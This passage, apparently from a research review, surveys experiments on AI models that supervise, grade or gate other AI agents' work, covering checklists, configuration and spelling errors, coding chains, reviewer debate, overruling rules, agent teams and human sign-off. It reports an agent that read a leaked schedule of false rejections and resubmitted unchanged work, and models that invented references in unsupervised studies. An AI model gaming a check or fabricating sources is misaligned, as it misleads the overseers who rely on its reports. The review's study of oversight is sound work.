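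The researchers split this item in two, one about the final statistical model and one about all the statistical models, and made other items more specific. Agreement among the five models and the human expert rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Some of this gain probably came from dropping four troublesome items. The human expert had also answered the old wording, so the researchers had to match those answers to the new items.

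Newer models also accept partial compliance. In an example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), an item required a programmer to combine similar tests, and GPT-5.4 passed the work after seeing that the programmer had combined some of them. An item such as "all settings match the brief" invites the same mistake, which is a reason to give each setting its own row.

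### Errors that are not on the list

Each of the imitation cloud systems also had a third real weakness, which the people and models writing the lists never saw. The handwritten items caught none of the 12 reports that left it out. Another list included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. That list caught all 12, and the open question caused no false alarms.

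When Opus revised this list, it deleted the question in nearly every system, calling it "the vague completeness check" in one note. Opus's revised lists caught 3 of the 12 reports in one run and 1 in another. Sonnet kept the question but rewrote it as a closed list of the weaknesses it expected, and its revision also caught 3.

This doesn't show that a checklist distracts a model from other errors. The grader could only answer the checklist items, so it had nowhere to record a different problem. Without a checklist, Sonnet had passed every report that missed a planted weakness, so it might well have missed the third one anyway.

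*JuICE* (2026) gives better evidence of distraction. It tests how well models find cultural errors in text, from plain inaccuracies to subtler misrepresentations. Giving the models definitions and examples of all seven kinds of error increased recall by 4.5 percentage points for the plain kinds and 6.8 for the subtle ones. But when the examples covered only the two plain kinds, recall fell for four of the five subtle kinds. Worked examples of a few common mistakes may therefore make a supervisor worse at finding other kinds.

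Models are particularly weak at catching omissions, as Song also found. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models checked answer keys with planted defects. The models caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. Chen and colleagues explain that to notice an omission, the reviewer first has to work out what should be there.

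Models also leave things out when they write answer keys. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), an automatic grader attributed 316 faults in such keys to omissions and 33 to wrong inclusions. The ratio is rough, because the grader upheld only a quarter of its failing verdicts on these questions when it was rerun.

The open question in the cloud experiment probably worked because the grader could compare the report with a full inventory. A similar item for the training run could ask the supervisor to list every loaded setting that the brief doesn't mention. The supervisor would then have a definite set of settings to search, which a general request to look for other problems doesn't provide.

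### Misconfigurations

*Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models that are now two or more years old, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. The paper's system, Ciri, gives a model a configuration file, a few solved examples and relevant pieces of the program's code, then asks it to find mistakes. Ciri repeats the question and takes the most common answer.

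The researchers planted errors in configuration files for ten widely used programs, such as the databases PostgreSQL and Redis. They identified a rule that each setting must obey, then generated a value that broke it. Examples include a network address of 256.123.45.6, whose first number can't exceed 255, and a setting that the installed version no longer supports. Each faulty file had one error, and half the files were correct.

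Claude 3 Sonnet had the best overall result, finding 79% of the wrong settings with 57% precision. It flagged 85% of the faulty files with 75% precision. Half the files were faulty, so it also flagged about 28% of the correct ones. At the same rates, if only 5 of every 100 files had an error, it would flag about 4 of them along with 27 correct files.

Without the solved examples, Sonnet's precision on individual settings fell from 57% to 20%. The best mix of examples was three faulty files and one correct one. In a smaller test with GPT-3.5, using only faulty files as examples reduced recall. The researchers suggest that the model became fixed on those particular errors, much as in *JuICE*.

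The models were good at finding values that had the wrong format or were outside the permitted range, with an average F1 of about 0.8. The average was only 0.3 for settings that conflicted with another setting or with the program's version. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.04 on conflicts where one setting controls whether another has any effect. In one example, a file set how often to renew security keys, but another setting had turned secure authentication off.

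Ciri did better on 51 misconfigurations from real systems. With Claude 3 Opus, it found 45 and raised one false alarm. Three of the six it missed were conflicts between settings, and the other three depended on the computer where the program ran. Ctest, which runs a program's own tests with the new configuration, found 41. It took 20 to 230 minutes per file, compared with 20 to 60 seconds for Opus.

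Ctest and Ciri miss different problems. Ctest can detect a problem with the computer itself, which Ciri can't. But some planted errors passed Ctest because the program silently used its default value instead, as happened with the misspelled early-stopping key. The models flagged these errors, probably because the values broke the documented rules.

Models were also better at finding errors in well-known settings, measured by the number of Google results for the setting's name, but they raised more false alarms on those settings too. Models may therefore miss more errors in a research team's own training script, whose settings may not appear anywhere online.

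The learning rate and October's folder in the training run were valid values that were wrong for the purpose. None of the planted errors was of this kind, so Ciri's recall is weak evidence of how often a model would notice either one.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) points out that changing a few lines can disrupt a network, while a larger change can be harmless. The benchmark therefore compares how the faulty and correct networks forward traffic, not how much their files differ.

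### Spelling mistakes

Before a language model receives text, software divides it into tokens, which are chunks of one or more characters, and converts each token to a number. The model doesn't receive the letters themselves, so it has to learn from its training data which letters each token contains. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that this is the usual explanation for why well-known models miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". Many newer models get that question right, but some still get small variations of it wrong.

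*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) measured how well small open models spell out a single token. One Llama 3 model was right 94% of the time, while Amber, an older model, was right 59% of the time. All the models were at least 94% accurate on the first letter but did worse on later ones. "Halvorsen" and "Halverson" differ only in their fifth and eighth letters, though a model would probably read each name as several tokens.

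A misspelling also changes how a model's tokenizer splits a word. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of "doctor" typed as "doctro", which is split into unfamiliar pieces. These could make the mistake easier to notice. But models also learn to understand text with typos, so a supervisor may read `early_stoping_patience` as "early stopping" and miss the error.

*Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model* (2025) reports how many planted misspellings a model found in formal specifications, which are precise descriptions that software uses to generate a control program. A single wrong letter can matter in these specifications. With no examples, the model found 82% of the misspellings with 82% precision. A method designed for the task raised precision to 99% but still found only 85% of the misspellings.

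Models that correct text often change things that were already right. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini made final corrections to English text that other systems had edited. The GPT models fixed more errors, but made so many unnecessary changes that the overall score fell.

*CLFEC* (2026) measures this tendency by counting the edits that models make to error-free professional Chinese text. A system that had to list its tasks before editing made far fewer unnecessary changes than systems that found and rewrote errors in a single pass. This is another reason not to let the supervisor edit.

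Unnecessary changes are a particular problem in specialist writing, where a correct term may look like a mistake. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) notes that people who correct medical spelling often prefer high precision for this reason. It also shows that small mistakes can greatly affect later steps. In one study, correcting planted misspellings in surgical pathology records raised the F1 score of medical-term extraction software from 0.60 to 0.85.

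Names are even harder to check, because a spell-checker may accept the incorrect "Halverson" and underline the correct "Halvorsen" if only the first is in its dictionary. If the brief lists the correct names, checking them becomes a simple comparison.

### Ordinary software compared with models

Unlike deterministic checks, models can give a different answer each time. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran five identical security scans of ten small JavaScript projects with each of several models. Nearly half of the problems that only the models reported appeared in just one of the five scans. The best model found only 81% of the vulnerabilities that Snyk's scanner found, but this result is less informative because Snyk sells that scanner and used it as the standard.

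Repeatable answers can still be wrong. *InterA11y* (2026) compared website accessibility checkers on problems that appear only when someone interacts with the page. A combination of rule-based tools found 33.5% of the problems, and 30.3% of its flags were false. Language-model systems found about 30–50% of the problems. Most of their false alarms came from incomplete evidence or misreading the evidence or the rules. Rule-based tools do best on defects that their developers anticipated, as in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*.

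Most of the errors in the training run are the kind that ordinary software handles well, if it can read the brief. The table shows what each check could catch. The first three columns follow from what the software compares, while the last is a judgement based on the experiments above.

| Error | Spell-checker | Validator without the brief | Exact comparison with the brief | Model with the brief |
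|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of 0.0002 | No | Only if its permitted range stops lower | Yes | Probably |
| October's folder | No | No, because the folder exists | Yes | Probably |
| `early_stoping_patience` | Perhaps | Yes, if it rejects unknown keys | Yes, if it reads the settings after loading | May overlook it |
| "Halverson" | Probably not | No | Yes, if it searches for the exact name | Probably |
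| Unsuitable learning rate in the brief | No | No | No | Perhaps, if asked |
| Unusual messages in November | No | No | No | Only with other months to compare |

Spell-checkers can't be relied on to catch the third error, because many skip names in code and "stoping" is a real word in mining. The last two are errors of judgement. A model might detect that November was different, but only the researcher can decide whether to train on that month's data anyway.

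Exact comparison has the best record in the table, but somebody has to write the comparison and provide the expected values in machine-readable form. It would also reject "2e-5" for 0.00002 if it compared text instead of numbers, and it would raise the same false alarm as the supervisor about the batch size unless it multiplied 8 by the number of processors.

A team can also combine the two approaches. *Checkstyle+* (2025) adds a language model to a program that checks Java style, and uses the model to check nine written guidelines. After the developers refined the prompt on ten files, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.81 on these guidelines. That recall is still lower than a program could achieve on rules it can test exactly.

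Another option is to have a model write the deterministic check. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (2026) gave four models plain descriptions of faults in Android apps and asked for programs to detect them. With only the description, success levelled off at 64.6%. Most failures were programs that would not compile, which a team would notice at once. The others compiled but failed to flag the fault they were meant to find. A check like that would silently pass every file, so a team should first run each new check on a file that contains the fault.

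## Experiments in which a review decides whether work proceeds

The experiments described so far scored reviewers on the errors they found, but no later work depended on their verdicts. When a review decides whether work proceeds, a missed error can spoil later steps, and a false alarm can lead the worker to change something that was right. Several experiments from 2026 measure both effects.

### Twenty requests in a row

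In the largest of these experiments, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) of Amazon examined what happens when coding agents build on their own unchecked work. They cut the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive changes. For each change, a model wrote a request describing the required behaviour, based on the tests that the project's developers had added. The agent received one request at a time, each in a new conversation, along with the code from its earlier work. It could write and run its own tests before submitting. The researchers then ran the developers' tests, which the agent never saw, and sent the next request whether or not the code passed.

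The ten agents completed an average of 51% of the chains, meaning that their final code passed every hidden test. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most, at 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 the fewest, at 39%. Yet agents succeeded on about 95% of single requests when they started from the developers' own code. At that rate, only 36% of 20-request chains would be free of failures. The agents completed just under 40% of the chains without any failure. In the other chains they completed, they had fixed their mistakes by the last request.

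The earlier calculation for gates between steps assumed that one error does not make later ones more likely, but that assumption fails here. After an undetected mistake, the agents failed the next request 18 percentage points more often on average, or nearly three times as often. Part of the increase arises because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder, but the agents failed the same requests 9 to 19 points less often when they started from the developers' code. Success rates also fell as failures accumulated, from 91–97%, depending on the model, with no earlier request still failing to 61–83% with three or more.

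When the earlier work had passed all its tests, who had written it made little difference: agents did only about 1 point worse on average with agent-written code than with the developers' code. Unchecked mistakes were the problem, and for all but one of the models, the most common kind was breaking something unrelated to the request.

Different models also failed on the same chains. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 16% of chains, and none completed another 16%. If their failures were independent, fewer than one chain would fall into either group. Eckhardt and Lee described this kind of shared difficulty. Retrying helps somewhat, because at least one of eight attempts succeeded on an average of 71% of chains, but a team would need a reliable check to know which attempt to keep.

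### What one correct message recovers

Cuadron and Gupta then repeated the chains with an outside check. After each failed request except the last, the agent received a message that verification had failed, with no details, and had one chance to repair its work. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points across the ten models. For three models, the gain could be due to chance. A repaired mistake no longer harmed the next request. Restarting on the same code without the message did not help, so the agents benefited from learning that they had failed rather than from a second look at the code.

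The repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain. They also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test. Each repair took place in a new conversation, so the agent first had to work out what it had done before.

Even perfect verdicts left many chains unfinished. In a separate test, five models worked in one continuous conversation, and a chain ended as soon as a repair failed, as it might at a real gate. Completion rose by 8 to 16 percentage points, but 22–59% of chains were still unfinished. The escape formula from the theory of layered checks assumes that somebody correctly fixes every flagged error, but these agents fixed only a third to a half of their mistakes in one round.

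Adding detail to the message helped more than repeating it. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their mistakes after the bare message, and 46–47% when the message also named the failing tests. With the bare message alone, they needed about three rounds to match that. After eight rounds, more than 40% of the mistakes remained. Naming the tests also led agents to change more code. In a version with new conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 broke a working test in 12% of the rounds that named the failing tests and 7% of the rounds that used the bare message.

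A failed checklist row gives even more detail than the name of a test, so a wrong learning rate should be easier for a worker to fix than the BOBA agents' mistakes were for them.

To measure the harm from false alarms, the researchers also rejected some correct submissions at random. The table shows the percentage of chains that two models completed in one continuous conversation. Each figure is based on 100 chains.

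| Supervisor | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 49 |
| Rejects every failure and no correct work | 60 | 64 |
| Also rejects 10% of correct work | 58 | 64 |
| Also rejects 20% | 54 | 58 |
| Also rejects 30% | 46 | 61 |
| Also rejects 40% | 49 | 53 |
| Also rejects 50% | 47 | 53 |

Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered results by at most 2 points, but there were so few chains that the true loss could be several points larger. The code still passed its tests after about 98% of the needless repairs. Rejecting half of the correct work, however, eliminated most of the gain, and needless repairs then took up about a third of all model calls.

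False alarms did more damage when each repair began in a new conversation. When one in ten correct submissions was rejected, 3.5% to 11.4% of the needless repairs broke a passing test, depending on the model. When half were rejected, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67 of 100 chains, compared with 76 under perfect verdicts and 69 with no supervisor. A fresh session is useful for the supervisor, but a worker repairing its own work may do better if it keeps the old conversation.

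The researchers had to run the continuous-conversation version twice because they first left the schedule of false alarms in a folder that the agents could open. GPT-5.6 read at least one of the files in 13–19% of attempts. In that run, it resubmitted its work unchanged after 11% of the false alarms, compared with 1.4% once the files were out of reach. A supervisor's notes should therefore be kept where the worker cannot read them, even if nobody suspects the worker of cheating.

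### Models as gatekeepers

In these experiments, the verdicts came from the developers' hidden tests, which a team adding something new does not have. The obvious substitute is a second model. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. The wrong ones were real mistakes that agents in the unchecked chains had submitted as finished. Each had a correct counterpart, written by the same agent for the same request. The reviewer did not know which model had written the code. It could write and run tests before accepting the work, rejecting it or abstaining.

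On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Seven of the ten were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The last two columns of the table apply five reviewers' rates to a hypothetical batch of 1,000 submissions, 50 of them wrong, which is roughly the failure rate on sound code.

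| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Real errors flagged, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 12 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 6 | 27 |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 4 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 23 | 394 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 30 | 555 |

GPT-6 Astra flagged 30 of the 50 real errors, one more than rejecting 58% of the submissions at random would flag. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than chance but missed 38 of the 50.

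The reviewers ran their own tests in 94–98% of reviews, but the results in those reviews were almost the same as in the rest. In a related experiment, four models wrote tests from the request alone, and only 30–56% of their test suites passed the developers' correct code. The other suites required something that the hidden tests did not, much as the model-written checklists in the cloud-security experiment required advice that nobody had asked for.

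That figure also raises a doubt about the benchmark. If so many tests based on a request reject the correct answer, some requests may be ambiguous, and a reviewer could not know which reading the hidden tests followed. Models wrote and audited the requests, and no person has reviewed them yet. In trials from the developers' code, two models made up to 16 attempts at each request and failed every time on a fifth of them. However, the agents in the chains passed these requests only 1 to 4 points less often than the rest, so they cannot explain much of the drop in completion.

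In the study, the three strict reviewers were harsher towards other models' code than towards their own, but no better at telling correct code from wrong code. They accepted 37–52% of other models' wrong code, compared with 68–82% of their own. They also rejected 45–61% of other models' correct code, compared with 14–34% of their own. These results therefore don't clearly support using a different model as supervisor.

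Nobody ran the chains with a model as the gate, so its effect can only be estimated roughly. Perfect verdicts raised completion by about 8 points. If the gain is proportional to recall, Claude Opus 5.5, which catches 23% of the errors, would add about 2 points before subtracting any loss from its false alarms. GPT-6 Astra would miss two in five errors and reject more correct work than in the worst row of the false-alarm table. The gate helps by stopping mistakes from spreading, but only if the verdict comes from something with access to the right answer, such as the hidden test in BOBA. Cuadron and Gupta suggest that a user can often supply the same information by trying a feature before asking for the next one.

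A supervisor with a checklist has an easier task than BOBA's reviewers, who had to decide whether a whole change was correct, including its effects on the rest of the program, without being given the expected results. The brief gives the expected result for items such as the learning rate or the data folder. When an item says only that the code should work, the supervisor's task is closer to theirs.

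### Reviewers who agree too easily

Each of BOBA's reviewers worked alone. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tested whether two reviewing agents do better by arguing. A worker writes a program, a reviewer assesses it, and a critic assesses the review. The program stays unchanged while they argue. If neither finds a flaw on the first pass, the system accepts the program. Otherwise they settle on a review, and the worker revises the program and submits it again.

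Qiu and Gill compared this method with five others on 105 competition programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role.

| Method | Who checks the program | Agents | Problems passed | Hard problems passed, of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nobody | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-Refine | The worker | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Single reviewer | One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
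| Two reviewers | Two reviewers working separately | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | Three separate reviewers and an agent that combines their verdicts | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | A reviewer and a critic | 3 | 87% | 43 |

Adding one or two ordinary reviewers made no visible difference, as one would expect if copies of a model miss the same mistakes. The critic seems to have helped, but the lead over MARS is about five problems, which could be due to chance.

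The same method came last when the task was to write the review itself. Qiu and Gill gave the reviewing agents 100 real code changes and scored their comments against those of the human reviewers. Adversarial Review had an F1 of 0.457, while the three other methods that use separate reviewers scored 0.495 to 0.503.

In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three tentative concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added a speculative one of its own. A model that scored the comments labeled three of the five as fabricated. In the other case, the reviewer approved the change, and the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill later confirmed. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic conceded, and the final review omitted the bug. MARS, whose reviewers never talk to each other, caught it.

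Both agents had instructions to reach a consistent review, and the easiest way to do that is to concede. Qiu and Gill call the resulting agreement false consensus. To anyone who reads only the final review, it looks like the result of two independent checks.

To fix this, they changed the instructions so that the critic had to cite evidence when it disagreed. The critic now chooses among three answers: it agrees, it disagrees and cites code that contradicts the finding, or it raises a concern that it cannot support with code. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer must revise the finding to account for the cited code. If the critic raises an unsupported concern, the reviewer must cite code that confirms or refutes the bug, and keep or drop the finding accordingly. F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the five results.

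Part of that gain may come from tuning, because the researchers wrote the new rule after studying failures on the same 100 changes. The lead over two separate reviewers is also only 0.03, and the scoring counts a valid comment as an error if no human reviewer happened to make it. Still, the rule is easy to adopt. If the supervisor in the training run had noticed something odd about `early_stoping_patience`, the rule would have required it to quote the key beside its correct spelling before dismissing the concern, which would have shown that the key was misspelled.

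The critic also had mixed effects on 500 real software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Adversarial Review resolved 75.2% of them, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for an unsupervised worker, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the unsupervised worker. In one issue about a plotting library, the critic flagged that the reviewer was addressing only a symptom, and the resulting patch was the only one to pass the tests. In another, the reviewer raised the case of a user calling a related function separately, and the critic did not object that this was outside the request. The worker rewrote working code to handle that case and the patch failed, whereas the unsupervised worker solved the issue with 24 lines.

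### When a reviewer may overrule the worker

A reviewer's speculation does harm only if the system acts on it. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) therefore studies the power to overrule a worker separately from the quality of the review. A worker chooses one of seven options. The choice must satisfy a fixed limit and, among the options that do, should have the best overall result. A reviewer then recommends an option. Under the first rule, the recommendation always replaces the worker's choice. Under the second, it does so only if the reviewer produces a record proving that the worker's choice breaks the limit and the replacement does not. Software checks this record against the task data. Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so any difference in results comes from the rule alone.

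The experiment used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and two invented kinds of task. In the first, the models chose a policy that had to stay acceptable to one protected person while suiting seven people as well as possible. In the second, they chose a set of public projects within a budget and with minimum coverage for a protected group. For each kind, Ali prepared 96 choices that were already the best, 96 that broke the limit, and 96 that respected the limit but were not the best. The table shows what reviewers with full power did with the first and last groups.

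| | Qwen, policies | Mistral, policies | Qwen, projects | Mistral, projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best choices spoiled, of 96 | 85 | 85 | 57 | 39 |
| Weaker choices improved to the best, of 96 | 2 | 6 | 49 | 84 |

When the worker's choice respected the limit, the evidence rule prevented all of the spoiling but also blocked all of the improvements, because the reviewer had no violation to prove. When the worker had broken the limit, the rule blocked only two successful repairs, both by Qwen in the project tasks.

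Which rule is better therefore depends on how often the worker is already right. Consider only choices that respect the limit, and let c be the share of them that are the best available. For Qwen on projects, the evidence rule saves 59.4% of the best choices and forgoes improvements to 51.0% of the others, so it comes out ahead when:

59.4 × c > 51.0 × (1 − c)

This holds when c is above 46%. The threshold is 68% for Mistral on projects, and 2% and 7% for the two models on policies. Workers that get 95% of their steps right, as the BOBA agents did on sound code, are well above all four. These thresholds give equal weight to a spoiled choice and a missed improvement, and they come from two small models, so only the method of calculation applies to other systems.

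Ali also tested whether the reviewers spoiled good work only because the form required a recommendation. In a new version with 48 tasks of each kind, the reviewers could retain the choice, replace it or escalate the case. Qwen retained all 48 of the best choices, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 of the best choices with worse ones. Neither model ever escalated. The option to retain a choice made Qwen safer but did not restrain Mistral. The evidence rule worked regardless of what the reviewer recommended.

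When the models made their own policy choices instead of receiving prepared ones, Qwen's reviewer corrected two and spoiled seven under full power, but corrected one and spoiled none under the evidence rule. Mistral's reviewer corrected six and spoiled four under full power, and changed no results under the rule.

The supervisor's false alarms about the batch size and the output folder in the training run would pass such an evidence rule, because both mismatches were real. Evidence rules filter out speculation, but they still let false alarms through when violations are poorly defined.

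### Teams of agents compared with one agent

BOBA probably has the fairest comparison of supervised and unsupervised work, because the same agents handled the same requests with and without an outside verdict. Comparisons of teams larger than a supervisor and a worker change more things at once, but they show what happens to correct answers as several agents handle them.

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave six published team designs the same model, tools and scoring as a single agent. The model was GPT-4.1, which is now old. Each design answered 3,302 questions three times. The questions came from ten benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning, reading, coding and following instructions.

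| Design | How it works | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 76.7% | 23,700 |
| EvoAgent | The system varies the agents' prompts | 79.7% | 30,000 |
| ChatEval | Agents with different roles discuss the answer | 74.9% | 103,000 |
| LLM-Debate | Agents debate rival answers | 74.7% | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | A controller plans the work and delegates it | 69.3% | 8,700 |
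| CAMEL | Agents with assigned roles exchange messages | 68.6% | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | Agents converse in a set pattern | 67.9% | 11,600 |

Five of the six teams were less accurate than the single agent in every run. ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and still scored lower. These scores are averages, and results varied widely between tasks. ChatEval scored 22 points higher than the single agent at following detailed instructions, where an answer has to meet several explicit requirements. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, it scored 4%, compared with the single agent's 49%.

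Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the team's final answer on 371 school mathematics problems from one ChatEval run. The discussion turned 6 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. In one example, the correct answer remained in the agents' messages but did not reach the final output. In work that Ali cites, Bertalanič and Fortuna similarly concluded that unguided discussion among copies of a model could disrupt correct reasoning, and that having each copy correct itself alone was more cost-effective.

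Jarvis is the design most like a team with a manager, because one controller divides up the work. It scored 7 points below the single agent on the ten benchmarks. But in one run on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require searching for information and reading files, it scored 47% against the single agent's 38% and used fewer tokens. A controller may help when a job divides naturally into parts and hurt performance when the job is one chain of reasoning.

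None of these teams had a supervisor that compared finished work with a list of expected values, so the results don't establish how well the workflow performs. They do show that a test of it should count the correct answers that review spoils as well as the wrong ones it fixes, because a system whose reviewer intervenes often can look careful while losing accuracy.

### Errors of judgement

All of these experiments used tasks with a right answer. Models are much weaker at deciding whether research is worth doing, where there is no answer key. TASTE, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), has models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

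Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched only about 53% of the time. Among preferences held with strong confidence after discussion, they matched 68% of the time. The final benchmark also requires a gap of at least two points between the scores, which leaves 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

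The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models at general agent tasks. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

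These scores warrant some caution. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, and the researchers found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model used few tokens and could not search the web. More effort might raise both the human and the model scores.

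Results were more favourable to models in *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), where one AI judge agreed with people about which of two scientific proposals was better 80.5% of the time, close to the 83.1% for human reviewers. But it identified the best proposal in a group only 55% of the time, against 70% for people. Another judge, from the Qwen family, gave scores about as close to the human average as a person's, but its ranking of the proposals had almost no relation to the human ranking. A supervisor's scores can therefore look well calibrated and still be of little use for choosing between options.

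*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested this kind of judgement against experimental results instead of opinions. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments, predicted which would succeed and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted every experiment. The models' top-ranked experiments were the most valuable ones more often than random picks would have been, but Kanke could not show that ranking worked better than taking the first experiment each model wrote. The study also did not detect that the models' predictions were more accurate than those of a fresh session that had seen only the paper and the planned experiments. Teams of agents cost more than single agents and did not clearly produce better proposals.

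These results are a poor guide to how a supervisor will handle small, listed errors. In TASTE, the reviewer has to predict how useful a piece of research will be, and the experts initially agreed on little more than half of the pairs. In a checklist row, the researcher has already made the judgement and recorded the result, so the supervisor only has to read a value and compare it. Six handwritten items were enough for a model to catch every flawed report in the cloud-security experiment, but no comparable list exists for recognising a promising research idea. The supervisor may well be reliable at checking whether the configuration uses November's folder but close to guessing when it judges whether training on November's messages is worth three days of processor time.

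## Studies of the person who signs off

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had the same model do social science research with and without human gates, which are points where a person decides. They built HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), in which a language model does most of the reasoning and writing for a study and a person decides at three gates. The gates cover, in order, the research question, the identification strategy (the argument for why the data can show cause and effect and not just a correlation), and whether to publish. The person settles the question and the strategy before seeing the final estimates, so an attractive result can't influence either choice.

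HLER also uses fixed code to prepare the data and estimate the effects. In the comparison system, the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) wrote that code itself, and no person stepped in between stages. The two systems used identical prompts for the other tasks they shared. Each system ran 25 studies on each of four datasets: UK Biobank, two large Chinese surveys, and population registers from the Qing dynasty. Three experts judged the results without being told which system had produced them.

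| | Gates and fixed code | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Question feasible with the data | 83% | 37% |
| Credible identification strategy | 65% | 31% |
| Results, text and references consistent | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a critical failure | 16% | 72% |

Invented references and facts were the main problem in 21 of the 100 studies without gates or fixed code, but in only 3 of those with them. The difference in failure rates was largest for the Qing registers, where 16% of studies failed with gates and fixed code and 88% failed without them. Zhu and colleagues had predicted that gates and fixed code would help most with data the model was unlikely to know well. A search of medical literature returned two results for the Qing registers and more than 5,000 for each of the other datasets. However, each group had only 25 studies, so the differences between datasets could be due to chance.

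### What counted as a failure

The 16% failure rate looks too low, because 35% of HLER's studies lacked a credible identification strategy. This is probably because a study counted as a failure only if the system approved or advanced it with a critical defect. If the person refused to approve a flawed study, Zhu and colleagues counted the flaw as contained. They don't report how many studies ended this way.

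This rule makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research from being published. It is less useful to a team that needs finished work, because a person who refused every study would have a failure rate of zero. If every study without a credible identification strategy counted as a failure, HLER's rate would be at least 35%, about half the other system's 72%. The paper doesn't report how many sound studies the person refused. The experts also evaluated the gate decisions, and a recorded refusal would have revealed which system they were looking at.

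The main comparison changed both the gates and the data code. A further 80 studies, on the two Chinese surveys, separated them:

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data code | 4 of 20 failed | 7 of 20 failed |
| Model-written data code | 9 of 20 failed | 14 of 20 failed |

Across both rows, the gates reduced failures from 21 of 40 to 13, a difference that could be due to chance. Fixed code reduced them from 23 of 40 to 11, which is harder to explain by chance. The scoring rule also favoured the gates, so the experiment is better evidence for fixed code than for human sign-off. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the two reinforce each other, but that pattern depends on two studies out of 20.

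Zhu and colleagues did not measure attention, despite the paper's title. They did not record how long people spent at a gate, what they looked at, or whether another researcher would have decided differently.

In one case, the person had good grounds for refusing approval. The model had proposed measuring the effect of a rural health insurance scheme by comparing rural and urban residents. This works only if the two groups were following parallel trends before the scheme began, and a standard statistical test clearly showed that they weren't. The model played this down in its early drafts, but in later rounds of review, it was treated as a reason not to publish, and the person refused approval. Fixed code had run the test, so the person didn't have to spot the problem in the model's prose.

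### How people review AI-written code

Software projects keep records of who reviewed what, so researchers can study how people treat AI-written work in ordinary practice. These studies usually examine pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that other people can discuss before accepting them.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% showed some human participation.

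These figures are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The main difference was that about a quarter of their comments on AI-written code were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written code. The records also don't measure how carefully anyone read the code. A comment of "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counts as human review, but studying the code and silently accepting it does not.

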